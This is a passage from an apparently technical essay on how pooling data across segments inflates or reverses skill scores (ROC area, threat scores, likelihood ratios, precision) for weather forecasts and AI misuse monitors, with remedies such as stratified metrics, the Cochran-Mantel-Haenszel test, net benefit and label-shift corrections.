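Hamill and Juras imagined two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Each island's daily maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of α on island 1 and −α on island 2. The event being forecast is a maximum above zero. Forecasters know only each island's climate, so every forecast is another random draw from the same distribution, unrelated to the weather that follows. For probability forecasts, Hamill and Juras made 100 draws a day and used the share above zero as the probability.

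These forecasts have no skill on either island alone. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the Brier skill score, the ROC skill score (twice the ROC area minus 1) and the equitable threat score all rose as α increased.

At α = 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on island 1 and 16% on island 2, and the yes-or-no forecasts predict this event as often as it occurs on each island. The pooled hit rate is therefore 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16, or about 73%, and the pooled false-alarm rate is 27%, which give an equitable threat score of 0.30. Although the forecasts are random, the Brier skill score is about 0.46 and the ROC skill score about 0.68.

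The pooled scores compare these forecasts with a forecaster who expects the event on half of all days everywhere, and anyone who knows which island they are on can beat that. Pooling also inflates the scores of forecasts with real skill. When α is very large, good and mediocre forecasts both look almost perfect, so it is hard to tell which of two models is better.

### How one segment can dominate the result

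In a second simulation, the event was a temperature above 2. Forecasts on island 1 were again random, but those on island 2 correlated at 0.9 with the actual temperature. Hamill and Juras then raised the standard deviation of temperatures on island 2 from 1 to 3, which made the event much more common there.

| | Base rate, island 1 | Base rate, island 2 | Threat score, island 1 | Threat score, island 2 | Pooled | Plain average |
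|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 on island 2 | 2.3% | 2.9% | −0.002 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation 3 on island 2 | 2.3% | 26% | −0.002 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

These are equitable threat scores. In the second row, the pooled score is close to island 2's because that island supplies nearly all the hits. A reader who saw only the 0.50 would not guess that the forecasts are worthless on half the days. Pooling can also understate skill, for example if the good forecasts came from the island with the rarer event, but in the experience of Hamill and Juras, overstatement is more common.

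They also checked the effect on real rain forecasts, made with one unchanged method for January and February of 1979 to 2003 at grid points about 32 km apart across the contiguous United States. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours. Pooling all points and years in one table gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. Sorting the points into six groups by how often such rain falls, and averaging the groups' scores weighted by group size, gave about 0.28. Using more groups made little difference.

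Some of that gap reflects real skill, because the forecasts did better in the wet south-east and on the west coast than in the dry north-western Great Plains, and pooling gives wet places more weight. The equitable threat score also rises with the base rate, so even the 0.28 depends on the mix of climates. The reanalysis shows that the method of aggregation can change a published score by almost half, but it can't measure how good the forecasts were independently of climate.

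### The remedies and their cost

Hamill and Juras advise calculating scores separately for groups with similar base rates. For a single number, they suggest averaging the groups' scores, weighted by the number of items in each group. With the Brier skill score, giving each island its own base rate as a reference corrects the first simulation but not the second, where island 2 still dominates. To weight the islands equally, one has to calculate each island's skill score first and then average them.

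Another remedy is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature in the top tenth for its location. Hamill and Juras admit that this may not answer the researcher's original question. It almost certainly wouldn't for misuse, because a conversation can be more suspicious than 99% of the others in its segment without violating any policy. Their last piece of advice, which transfers easily, is to put forecasts without skill through the whole calculation and check that they score zero.

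They also raise the main objection to splitting the data. Forecasters often pool because their samples are small, and splitting makes each group's score noisy, so a few outliers can distort the average. Estimating each group's base rate from the same data adds another error. The reference forecast is then built from the same outcomes used to score it, which makes the real forecast's skill look too low. Long independent records or cross-validation help where they are available.

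### Random alerts with a likelihood ratio of 8.4

Consider a developer with two products, a tool for security work and a general chat service. Misuse makes up 10% of the first product's conversations and 0.1% of the second's. The monitor reacts to technical vocabulary that has nothing to do with misuse. It flags half of the conversations in the security tool and 1% of those in general chat, in both cases at random with respect to the actual events. The expected counts are:

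| | Security tool | General chat | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Real events | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Hits | 500 | 0.9 | 500.9 |
| False alarms | 4,500 | 899.1 | 5,399.1 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 1% | 46.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| **Likelihood ratio** | **1** | **1** | **8.4** |

Within each product, alerts are unrelated to misuse, but when the developer pools the two products, an alert appears to multiply the odds of misuse by 8.4. Pooling also inflates other scores that don't depend on the base rate within a segment, giving a Peirce score of 0.40 and an odds ratio of 15.

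For a monitor like this one, the pooled hit rate is the average of the segments' flag rates weighted by their numbers of events, and the pooled false-alarm rate is the same average weighted by their numbers of harmless items. The two pooled rates differ whenever segments with higher base rates also have higher flag rates. Segments A, B and C from the earlier example avoid this problem only because they all have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, so the pooled likelihood ratio is still 90.

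Pooling can also hide skill that every segment has. Suppose the developer sets a very strict threshold in the security tool to spare legitimate researchers, so the monitor now flags 2% of events and 1% of harmless conversations there, compared with 20% and 10% in general chat. An alert doubles the odds of misuse in both products. But the pooled hit rate is 3.5% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.38, as if an alert were evidence of innocence. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper that Hamill and Juras cite. They also quote the statistician William Cochran's 1954 warning against merging two-by-two tables if the probability of the event obviously varies between them.

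Pooled precision matched none of the segments in the earlier example, and the same happens with real data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for a program that looks for traces of US economic announcements in a series of market prices. The share of detections that were false was 0% among the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, 9% among candidate dates for employment reports and 82% among those for inflation reports, with a pooled figure of 59%. Every candidate in the first group was a real announcement, so no detection there could be false. In the other two, the published counts imply that a detection multiplied the odds of a real announcement by about 2.2 and 1.9, respectively. The program was therefore about equally informative in both, although its precision was 91% for employment reports and 18% for inflation reports.

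### Which pairs the ROC area compares

The ROC area compares pairs of one event and one harmless item. In pooled data, the two may come from the same segment or from different ones, so

pooled ROC area = w × area within segments + (1 − w) × area between segments

where w is the share of pairs from the same segment. Only the first term shows whether the monitor can tell events from harmless items of the same segment.

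*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run with its task's failure rate, using no information about the run itself, has an ROC area of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within each task, all runs have the same score, so the area is 0.50. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, 82 compare different tasks, and the predictor ranks 81 of those correctly.

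With many tasks, only a small share of pairs are within the same task. They made up less than 0.07% of the pairs in the corpora for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report the share. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern when using a language model's internal state after only four tokens to predict whether it would solve a mathematical problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar result for a measure of a model's confidence in its own answer.

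| What the score uses | Pooled ROC area | Within the same task or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate only (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First five turns of the agent's run (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Internal state after four tokens (Bulut) | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Confidence in the answer (*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*) | 0.799 | 0.583 |

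Bulut's two figures come from different subsets of the same collection, so the difference between them is only approximate. But it is far too large to be explained by the difference in subsets.

These studies predict failure rather than misuse, and their groups are single tasks or problems. A developer with a few large segments would have a higher share of pairs within segments (16% for the two products above and a third for segments A, B and C), but the problem is still serious. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives a formula for the ROC area of a score that depends only on group membership. By that formula, ranking items only by their segment's base rate gives a pooled area of 0.91 for the two products and 0.80 for A, B and C, so a monitor's pooled result has to beat those figures rather than 0.5.

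The effect also occurs with only two groups of equal standing. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic example in which a map coordinate predicted the location of points with an ROC area of 0.73 over the whole region but only 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves.

The remedy is a stratified area, which compares each event only with harmless items from its own segment. Biostatisticians use the same idea in covariate-adjusted ROC curves, which average the curves for separate patient groups, weighting each by its number of cases. Hamill and Juras weight by items instead, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues by pairs. A stratified area is hard to interpret unless its weights are stated, because the choice can change the result greatly. If the invented monitor kept its ROC area of 0.945 in segments B and C but had only 0.5 in A, the stratified area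 would be 0.80 with weights by events and 0.54 with weights by items.

### Does knowing the segment count?

A defender of pooled scores could reply that the forecasters on the two islands did know something. Forecasting 84% on one island and 16% on the other is better than forecasting 50% on both. Similarly, a conversation is more likely to involve misuse if it comes from the security tool.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't rescue the alerts. Information theory separates the two contributions exactly. Start with the uncertainty about whether an item is a real event, measured as entropy. Subtract the uncertainty that remains once the segment is known, and then what remains once both segment and alert are known. The two reductions add up to the total, which is the chain rule for mutual information:

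**information from segment and alert = information from the segment + information the alert adds within the segment**

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the average of the mutual information within each segment, weighted by the segment's number of items. The table shows the rule applied to both invented examples, with totals over all items in bits.

| | Two products, random alerts | Segments A, B and C |
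|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty at the start | 8,670 | 3,986 |
| Reduction from knowing the segment | 2,954 | 799 |
| **Further reduction from the alert** | **0** | **1,506** |
| Reduction from the alert for a reader who does not know the segment | 1,038 | 1,649 |

The likelihood ratio of 8.4 is correct for somebody who sees an alert but not the product it came from, though that person would learn almost three times as much from the product's name. Developers already know which product a conversation belongs to, so the random alerts add nothing for them. In A, B and C, by contrast, the alerts provide about two thirds of the combined information.

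Information about a segment is useful for decisions about the whole segment. For example, a developer could use its base rate to decide where to send human reviewers, but not to decide which account to suspend. Similarly, when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs with a fixed computing budget, choosing tasks by their expected difficulty and computing needs solved more tasks than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Stopping runs early began to help only when the area under the ROC curve within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

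One can estimate the alert's contribution by fitting two models, one that uses only the segment and one that also uses the alert, and comparing their log loss, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts. If both models predict as well as their information allows, the reduction in log loss equals the conditional mutual information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two such models on 6,727 agent runs. Adding the complete run to a model that already used how often the same agent had failed at the task reduced log loss from 0.350 to 0.340, or by about 0.015 bits per run. It also raised the pooled ROC area from 0.894 to 0.923, which looks like a larger improvement.

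### Testing for information within segments

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test checks whether alerts and events go together after allowing for differences between segments. Under the hypothesis that alerts carry no information, each segment has:

- expected hits = alerts × events ÷ items
- variance of hits = alerts × passes × events × harmless items ÷ [items² × (items − 1)]

The test sums the differences between actual and expected hits across all segments, squares that sum, and divides the square by the sum of the variances. If the alerts carry no information, the result exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

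For the random alerts in the two products, actual and expected hits are equal, so the statistic is 0. An ordinary test on the pooled table would compare 501 actual hits with 64 expected hits, a difference of 56 standard deviations. In the example of Simpson's paradox, the stratified test compares 38 actual hits with 20 expected hits and gives a statistic of 18.1. A value that high would occur by chance about once in 50,000 attempts, so the test detects the association that pooling had reversed.

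The test has two weaknesses. If alerts are associated with more misuse in one segment and less in another, the differences can cancel out, so it makes sense to look at each segment as well. The test also assumes that items are independent. Hamill and Juras warn that neighbouring grid points violate this assumption in weather data, and several conversations from one account would violate it too.

Shuffling is more flexible. An evaluator keeps the number of alerts in each segment fixed, reassigns them at random among that segment's items, and recalculates the metric. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled results at least as high as the real one. This works for graded scores and for any metric, even a pooled one, because the shuffled data contain the same differences between segments. In the two-product example, the shuffled likelihood ratios would centre on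 about 8.4, showing that the monitor's 8.4 is no higher than random alerts within each segment would typically produce. If one account contributes many conversations, the evaluator can shuffle them as a block, at least among accounts of similar size.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same method, shuffling successes and failures among runs by the same agent on the same task. After correcting for multiple testing, they found no significant signal in any test at early stages of a run. They interpret this as a lack of detectable information, not proof that there is none.

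### Which improvements a pooled score rewards

Developers also use scores to choose between versions of a monitor, and a pooled score can favour versions that do better on particular segments. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this for the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the hit rate as the threshold moves. This area is essentially average precision, and many researchers believe it is better than the ROC area when events are rare. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation.

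Their first theorem expresses both areas in terms of false-alarm rates. Set the threshold at the score of each real event in turn, and write F for the false-alarm rate there, q for the flag rate and π for the base rate:

ROC area = 1 − mean of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of (F ÷ q)

Dividing by q gives false alarms more weight at high thresholds, where the monitor flags few items.

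The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is swapping an event with a harmless item directly above it. Every such swap raises the ROC area by the same amount. The theorem states that the precision-recall area gains more the higher up the swap occurs, which is true when precision falls steadily down the list, as one would expect from a competent monitor, but not for every ranking. A swap between ranks r and r + 1 increases average precision by the precision at rank r + 1, divided by r and by the number of events. In a list with ten harmless items, then ten events, one harmless item and one last event, swapping ranks 21 and 22 therefore increases average precision more than swapping ranks 10 and 11.

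Segments with high base rates tend to occupy the top of a pooled list, which leads to the third theorem. It assumes two groups and a model that is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the swap that most increases the precision-recall area lies entirely within the higher-base-rate group with probability approaching 1.

McDermott and colleagues tested this on synthetic data from two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. They repeatedly improved a ranking, each time choosing the change that most increased either the ROC area or the precision-recall area. Optimising the precision-recall area benefited the 5% group much more, and in a version that chose among random reorderings of the list, the 1% group's ROC area fell. Optimising the pooled ROC area improved both groups. However, with only 200 items per group, or 100 in the version with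 random reorderings, a base rate of 1% means just one or two events.

Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained many models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and checked which of the two areas was associated with an advantage for the higher-base-rate group. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The effect was mild overall but grew with the difference in base rates, with a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons.

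The preference can become stronger at more extreme base rates, as the invented monitor shows. If a review queue ranks items from A, B and C by their true probability of being an event, given segment and alert, pooled average precision is 0.301. Removing ten of the 19 false alarms in C raises it to 0.326, while removing 5,000 of the 9,999 in A raises it only to 0.307. Pooled ROC area instead rises more for the change in A (about 0.001) than for the one in C (less than 0.00001), because A has over 500 times as many harmless items. McDermott and colleagues used groups of equal size in their experiments, so this bias in ROC area could not appear. Scores within segments are the better choice for a developer who wants every segment to improve, because neither pooled area is a safe guide to that.

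If all that matters is how many events one review team finds at the top of a common queue, favouring C may be right. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend the precision-recall area when avoiding false positives is important and fairness between groups is not a concern. They prefer the ROC area when no specific use is planned, when avoiding misses is especially important, or when several groups should benefit.

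Later publications disagree about the general question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling the ROC area misleading when events are rare. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does badly, expects the ROC area to work more consistently across different base rates. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still repeats the older advice, on the grounds that there can be many false positives even when the false-alarm rate is low. That is a good reason to report precision as well, but it doesn't answer the point about which groups benefit. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing performance in subgroups, includes a rescaled version of the precision-recall area that Flach and colleagues designed partly to remove its dependence on the base rate. *meval* also reports a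 previously unknown flaw in the usual calculation and adds a version that leaves out part of the curve.

### Comparing scores across groups

Even good ROC areas within every segment don't guarantee that scores mean the same thing in all of them. A monitor could rank conversations perfectly within each product but give harmless conversations in one product higher scores than real misuse in another. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore use three ROC areas for each group:

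- **Subgroup area:** events and harmless items both come from the group.
- **BPSN area** (background positive, subgroup negative): events come from the rest of the data and harmless items from the group. A low value warns of false alarms in the group.
- **BNSP area** (background negative, subgroup positive): harmless items come from the rest and events from the group. A low value warns of misses in the group.

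None of the three changes if only the group's base rate changes. This matters for detecting toxic online comments, because raters judged 8% of all comments in a large collection toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality.

An earlier metric, pinned AUC, lacked this property. It mixes a group's items with an equal number from the whole dataset and calculates one ROC area for the mixture. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan and colleagues removed half of the harmless comments containing the word "gay" from a balanced test set. An early toxicity classifier's pinned AUC for that group rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the classifier had become less biased, although it was unchanged.

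On the balanced test set, the same classifier had a subgroup area of 0.98 for comments with the word "homosexual", so it separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly. But its BPSN area was only 0.43, which means that more often than not it scored a harmless comment with that word higher than a toxic comment from the rest of the data. Any single threshold low enough to catch most toxic comments would therefore have flagged a large share of the harmless ones in this group. A later version had a BPSN area of 0.91.

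## Theory: thresholds and error costs in different segments

Whether to act on an alert depends partly on how much harm misses and false alarms do. In the three-segment example, the alerts are equally informative in all three segments, but under one plausible weighting of these harms, acting on them is very useful in segment B, slightly useful in C and harmful in A.

### Net benefit

Suppose flagging a real event prevents a harm P, and flagging a harmless item causes a harm L. If an item has probability p of being a real event, flagging it prevents more harm than it causes on average when p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L, that is, when p exceeds L ÷ (L + P). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold probability for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. If one missed event does as much harm as 99 false alerts, the threshold probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%.

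Net benefit applies the same weights to a whole segment. The term comes from decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for judging medical tests and prediction models. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula, which reads as follows with base rate π:

net benefit per item = π × hit rate − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × w

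Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, in this case 1 to 99. Multiplying the net benefit by the number of items gives hits − false alarms ÷ 99, in units of caught events. Decision curve analysis always compares the result with flagging everything and flagging nothing, two defaults that need no monitor.

| Net benefit | A: consumer chat | B: coding agents | C: accounts under investigation |
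|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the monitor's alerts | 90 − 9,999 ÷ 99 = **−11** | 90 − 999 ÷ 99 = **80** | 90 − 19 ÷ 99 = **90** |
| Flagging everything | −10,000 | −909 | 81 |
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor's advantage over the better default | −11 | 80 | 9 |

In segment A, precision is 0.9%, just below the threshold probability, so the developer does better to ignore the alerts. Net benefit is highest in C, but little of that benefit comes from the monitor. The base rate in C exceeds the threshold probability, and flagging every account without the monitor would give a net benefit of 81.

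These results depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false alert. The monitor beats both defaults in A if a miss is 111 to 98,990 times as bad as a false alert, in B if it is 11 to 9,890 times as bad, and in C if it is 0.2 to 188 times as bad. In every segment, the upper limit is the lower one multiplied by the monitor's odds ratio, 891. Any segment therefore has a range in which an informative monitor is worth using, and the base rate determines where that range lies.

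A developer in segment A could choose a milder response to alerts. If an alert only moves a conversation to a slightly weaker model, a miss might be as bad as 500 false alerts, and net benefit would rise to 70. The developer could also set a stricter threshold. Under the original weighting of misses and false alerts, the very cautious monitor from the earlier comparison, with one hit and ten false alerts, has a net benefit of 0.9. The looser monitor, which had the highest Peirce score, has a net benefit of −410.

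### Why segments cannot match on everything

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants. They compared false-alarm rates and found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's developer, Northpointe, compared precision and replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups.

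Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. The proof rearranges Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds after an alert equal precision ÷ (1 − precision), so solving for the false-alarm rate gives:

**false-alarm rate = odds of an event × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × hit rate**

Suppose two segments have the same precision, hit rate and false-alarm rate. If some alerts are real and some are false, none of these terms is zero, so the odds of an event must also be equal. Segments with different base rates therefore can't match on all three. The only useful exception is a monitor that never raises a false alarm. It could still miss events, but if the share of real events among passed items must also match, only a perfect classifier qualifies.

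Chouldechova analysed data from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and hit rates were the same for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the hit rate was also higher for black defendants. Base rates can differ far more between deployment segments. For the monitor to match its 83% precision in C at a hit rate of 90%, its false-alarm rate in A would have to fall from 1% to 0.0019%.

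Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- Real events get the same average probability in every group.
- Harmless items get the same average probability in every group.

All three can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let x be the average predicted probability for real events and y the average for harmless items. Calibration makes the overall average equal to the base rate π, so πx + (1 − π)y = π, and hence π ÷ (1 − π) = y ÷ (1 − x). If two groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same base rate, unless x = 1 and y = 0. In the example, calibrated probabilities average 0.8% for real events in A and 74% for real events in C.

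Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They did not recommend which condition to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, are less troubled by the conflict because they consider equal error rates and equal precision poor measures of fairness.

### Infra-marginality

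Two groups can have different success rates even when the same threshold applies to both, a problem called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Suppose white drivers have a chance of either 1% or 75%, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time. This can happen even with equal base rates, if the riskier type is about 1.5 times as common among black drivers.

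A threshold sets the minimum score for flagging an item, whereas precision averages over all flagged items, including those far above the threshold. For example, an alert passes the 1% threshold in both segments B and C, but precision is 8.3% in B and 83% in C. Unequal precision therefore doesn't prove that a developer holds one segment to a stricter standard.

Equal or even reversed precision doesn't prove fair treatment either. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues instead estimated that officers searched black drivers when the probability of finding contraband reached 6%, but white drivers only when it reached 9%. They inferred these thresholds from a statistical model that assumes a particular shape for the distribution of risk,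 and they concede that it is difficult to know for sure whether the comparison of hit rates or the threshold estimate is right in Raleigh.

AI developers have an easier task because they set the threshold themselves. They can check whether items that scored just above it turn out to be real events at similar rates across segments.

### Four policies compared

Comparing thresholds requires a graded score from the invented monitor. Suppose the scores of harmless items and real events follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3.61 apart. The resulting ROC curve includes the earlier hit rate of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table gives values for A, B and C in that order, still weighting one miss the same as 99 false alerts.

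| Policy | Probability at which flagging starts | Events found, out of 100 each | False-alarm rate | Precision | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on calibrated probability | 1% / 1% / 1% | 70 / 88 / 99 | 0.10% / 0.72% / 8.9% | 6% / 11% / 37% | 237 |
| Equal false-alarm rates of 1% | 0.07% / 0.7% / 26% | 90 / 90 / 90 | 1% / 1% / 1% | 0.9% / 8% / 83% | 159 |
| Equal precision of 10% | 1.8% / 0.9% / 0.01% | 64 / 88 / 100 | 0.06% / 0.80% / 47% | 10% / 10% / 10% | 229 |
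| Quota of 300 alerts per segment | 4% / 4% / 0.7% | 55 / 78 / 99 | 0.02% / 0.22% / 11% | 18% / 26% / 33% | 225 |

**One threshold on calibrated probability** requires equally strong evidence in every segment and has the highest net benefit by construction. It makes monitoring worthwhile even in A, where net benefit rises from −11 to 60. The burden falls on harmless accounts in C, where this policy flags about one in eleven, compared with one in a thousand harmless conversations in A. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the policy because it treats people with similar risk similarly, but they accept exceptions when costs differ between people, when resources are limited, or when one decision affects the value of others. For example, if an alert in C leads to suspension and an alert in A leads only to a weaker model, the threshold should be higher in C.

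They also warn that calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighbourhood, ignoring individual income, and its estimates would still be calibrated. Similarly, a monitor that gave every account in C a probability of 5% would be calibrated there, and a 1% threshold would flag them all.

**Equal false-alarm rates** give every harmless item the same chance of a false alert. But at a common rate of 1%, the developer acts on some conversations in A with a 0.07% chance of being harmful and ignores accounts in C with a 25% chance. Users in A receive 9,999 of the 11,017 false alarms, and ten events in C go undetected, although catching most of them would cost little. The best common rate for these costs, about 0.25%, raises total net benefit only to 209. According to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), equalising either false-alarm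 rates or flag rates requires a separate risk threshold for each group.

**Equal precision** gives everyone who is flagged the same chance of being innocent, but the developer can achieve it in C only by flagging more harmless accounts. To bring precision down to 10%, the monitor has to flag 47% of the harmless accounts there. A common precision of 2% would require the developer to flag the least suspicious accounts in C and spare the most suspicious, because flagging every account there already gives 5%. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) proves that the best rule under equal precision can take this form, and calls it a kind of unfairness within the group.

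**A review quota per segment** makes the reviewers' workload predictable and ensures that every segment gets some review. It covers a larger share of small segments, since 300 alerts are 15% of all accounts in C but only 0.03% of conversations in A. In this example, reviewers find 232 events under the quota, nearly as many as the 234 or so they would find if the same 900 reviews were distributed by a common risk threshold. With a quota proportional to traffic, they would find only about 124, because C would receive one or two reviews.

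A fixed quota also simplifies the choice between monitors. If both must flag exactly K items in a segment, each additional hit means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm. The monitor with more hits is therefore better, however misses and false alarms are weighted.

### Moving a probability to another base rate

The policy with one threshold needs probabilities that are correct in every segment, but developers often calibrate scores on a test set with far more events than real traffic. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

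new odds = old odds × (odds of an event in the new segment ÷ odds of an event in the old data)

Suppose half the items in a test set are real events and the monitor gives one item a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In segment A, the odds become 9 × 1/9,999, which is a probability of 0.09%. The same score corresponds to a probability of 0.9% in B and 32% in C, so it would justify an alert at the 1% threshold only in C.

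Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, state the assumption behind this correction, known as label shift. Real events must look the same in both populations, as must harmless items, and only their proportions can differ. That is plausible for a disease that causes the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in one hospital. The correction is wrong if the mix of inputs differs but a given input is equally likely to be a real event in both populations. For example, if a request to break into a named company's network is equally likely to be malicious in chat and in a coding product, its estimated probability of being malicious should be the same in both, even if such requests are more common in one. In practice, segments may violate both assumptions.

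The correction also requires the new base rate. Flores, Smith and colleagues treat this rate as known but acknowledge that it may be uncertain or drift. Even a small error can matter, because an alert in A would cross the 1% threshold if the true base rate were 0.0112% instead of 0.01%.

Reweighting a test set in the same way lets an evaluator compare groups at equal base rates. The paper applies this to predictions of death in American intensive-care units. A difference in accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients came entirely from their different death rates. At equal death rates, the predictions were consistently worse for African American patients. The public dataset was too small to generalise from, but the method suits any score that changes with the base rate.

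### Averaging over plausible costs

Few developers could say with confidence that a miss is exactly 99 times as bad as a false alert. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose specifying a range for this ratio and averaging the cost of errors over it. They set the cost of a false alert at c and that of a miss at 1 − c, which makes c the threshold probability. They call the average cost per item "regret". Net benefit is then the base rate minus regret ÷ (1 − c).

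The ordinary Brier score is already such an average. It equals twice the mean regret when c varies evenly from 0 to 1, if the decision-maker always flags items whose stated probability exceeds c. Half of that range consists of cases in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. In 2017, Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score for including costs that no clinician would consider plausible. The bounded version keeps only the costs between a and b:

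mean regret = [mean of (y − clipped p)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] ÷ [2(b − a)]

Here p is the monitor's probability and y is 1 for a real event and 0 otherwise. Clipping raises values below a to a and lowers values above b to b. (The main text of the paper omits the 2, but its proof includes it. The omission doesn't affect which monitor scores better.)

Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking. When Flores and colleagues reproduced Assel's simulation, a highly sensitive test had a worse Brier score (0.41) than a highly specific one (0.14). But the sensitive test had the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5% and the better bounded Brier score between 5% and 20%. The researchers then compared models of breast-cancer risk, for which doctors recommend preventive treatment at thresholds of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model trained for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score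 but the best bounded one.

In the three-segment example, the bounded score can reveal that probabilities haven't been adjusted to a segment's base rate. Suppose the plausible thresholds run from 0.7% to 2%, so a miss is as bad as roughly 50 to 140 false alerts, and the developer uses the yes-or-no monitor in A with probabilities calibrated in C. The total regret in A averages 145. Adjusting the probabilities to A's base rate reduces it to 97, slightly better than the 99 for flagging nothing. The adjustment doesn't change the ROC area because the items stay in the same order.

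Averaging over a range of thresholds can hide a sharp change within it. In the reproduced simulation, treating everybody had almost the same net benefit as the best test when the threshold was 5%, but none when it was 20%. Supporters of decision curve analysis generally prefer to show the whole curve rather than average it, partly because the area under it has no clear interpretation. Flores and colleagues answer that regret does give the average a clear meaning, but they concede that this assumes flagging costs the same whether or not the event is real, and that the cost of a miss stays fixed as the cost of flagging varies. The first assumption is doubtful for misuse, since suspending a real attacker harms nobody the developer wants to protect.

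How to weight thresholds within the range is also a value judgement. An even average over thresholds from 0.1% to 10% puts about half the weight on values above 5%. An even average over log odds, which the paper's bounded version of log loss uses, puts half the weight on values above about 1%. For rare misuse, averaging over log odds is usually easier to defend because plausible cost ratios may span several orders of magnitude.

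Like the ordinary Brier score, the bounded version changes with the base rate, so a developer can use it to choose between two monitors in segment A, but not to decide whether one monitor works better in A than in C.

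## Studies across many sites: whether hit and false-alarm rates stay constant

So far, we have compared segments A, B and C assuming that the monitor catches 90% of events and flags 1% of harmless items in each segment. Hospitals and Wikipedia provide large amounts of data on whether such rates stay constant, because the same test or model runs at many sites with different base rates. The rates often differ between sites, and the likelihood ratio can change severalfold.

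### Label shift and the spectrum effect

Adjusting a probability to another base rate assumes label shift, which means that segments differ only in their proportions of events and harmless items. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes this as a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) the same, where y is an item's true class and x is what the monitor can observe about it. Under label shift, a monitor has the same ROC curve in every segment, and if it uses a common threshold, it also has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

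The assumption is attractive because it lets a developer estimate a segment's base rate without labelling anything there. For a yes-or-no monitor, the method of Lipton and colleagues amounts to solving the formula for the flag rate q:

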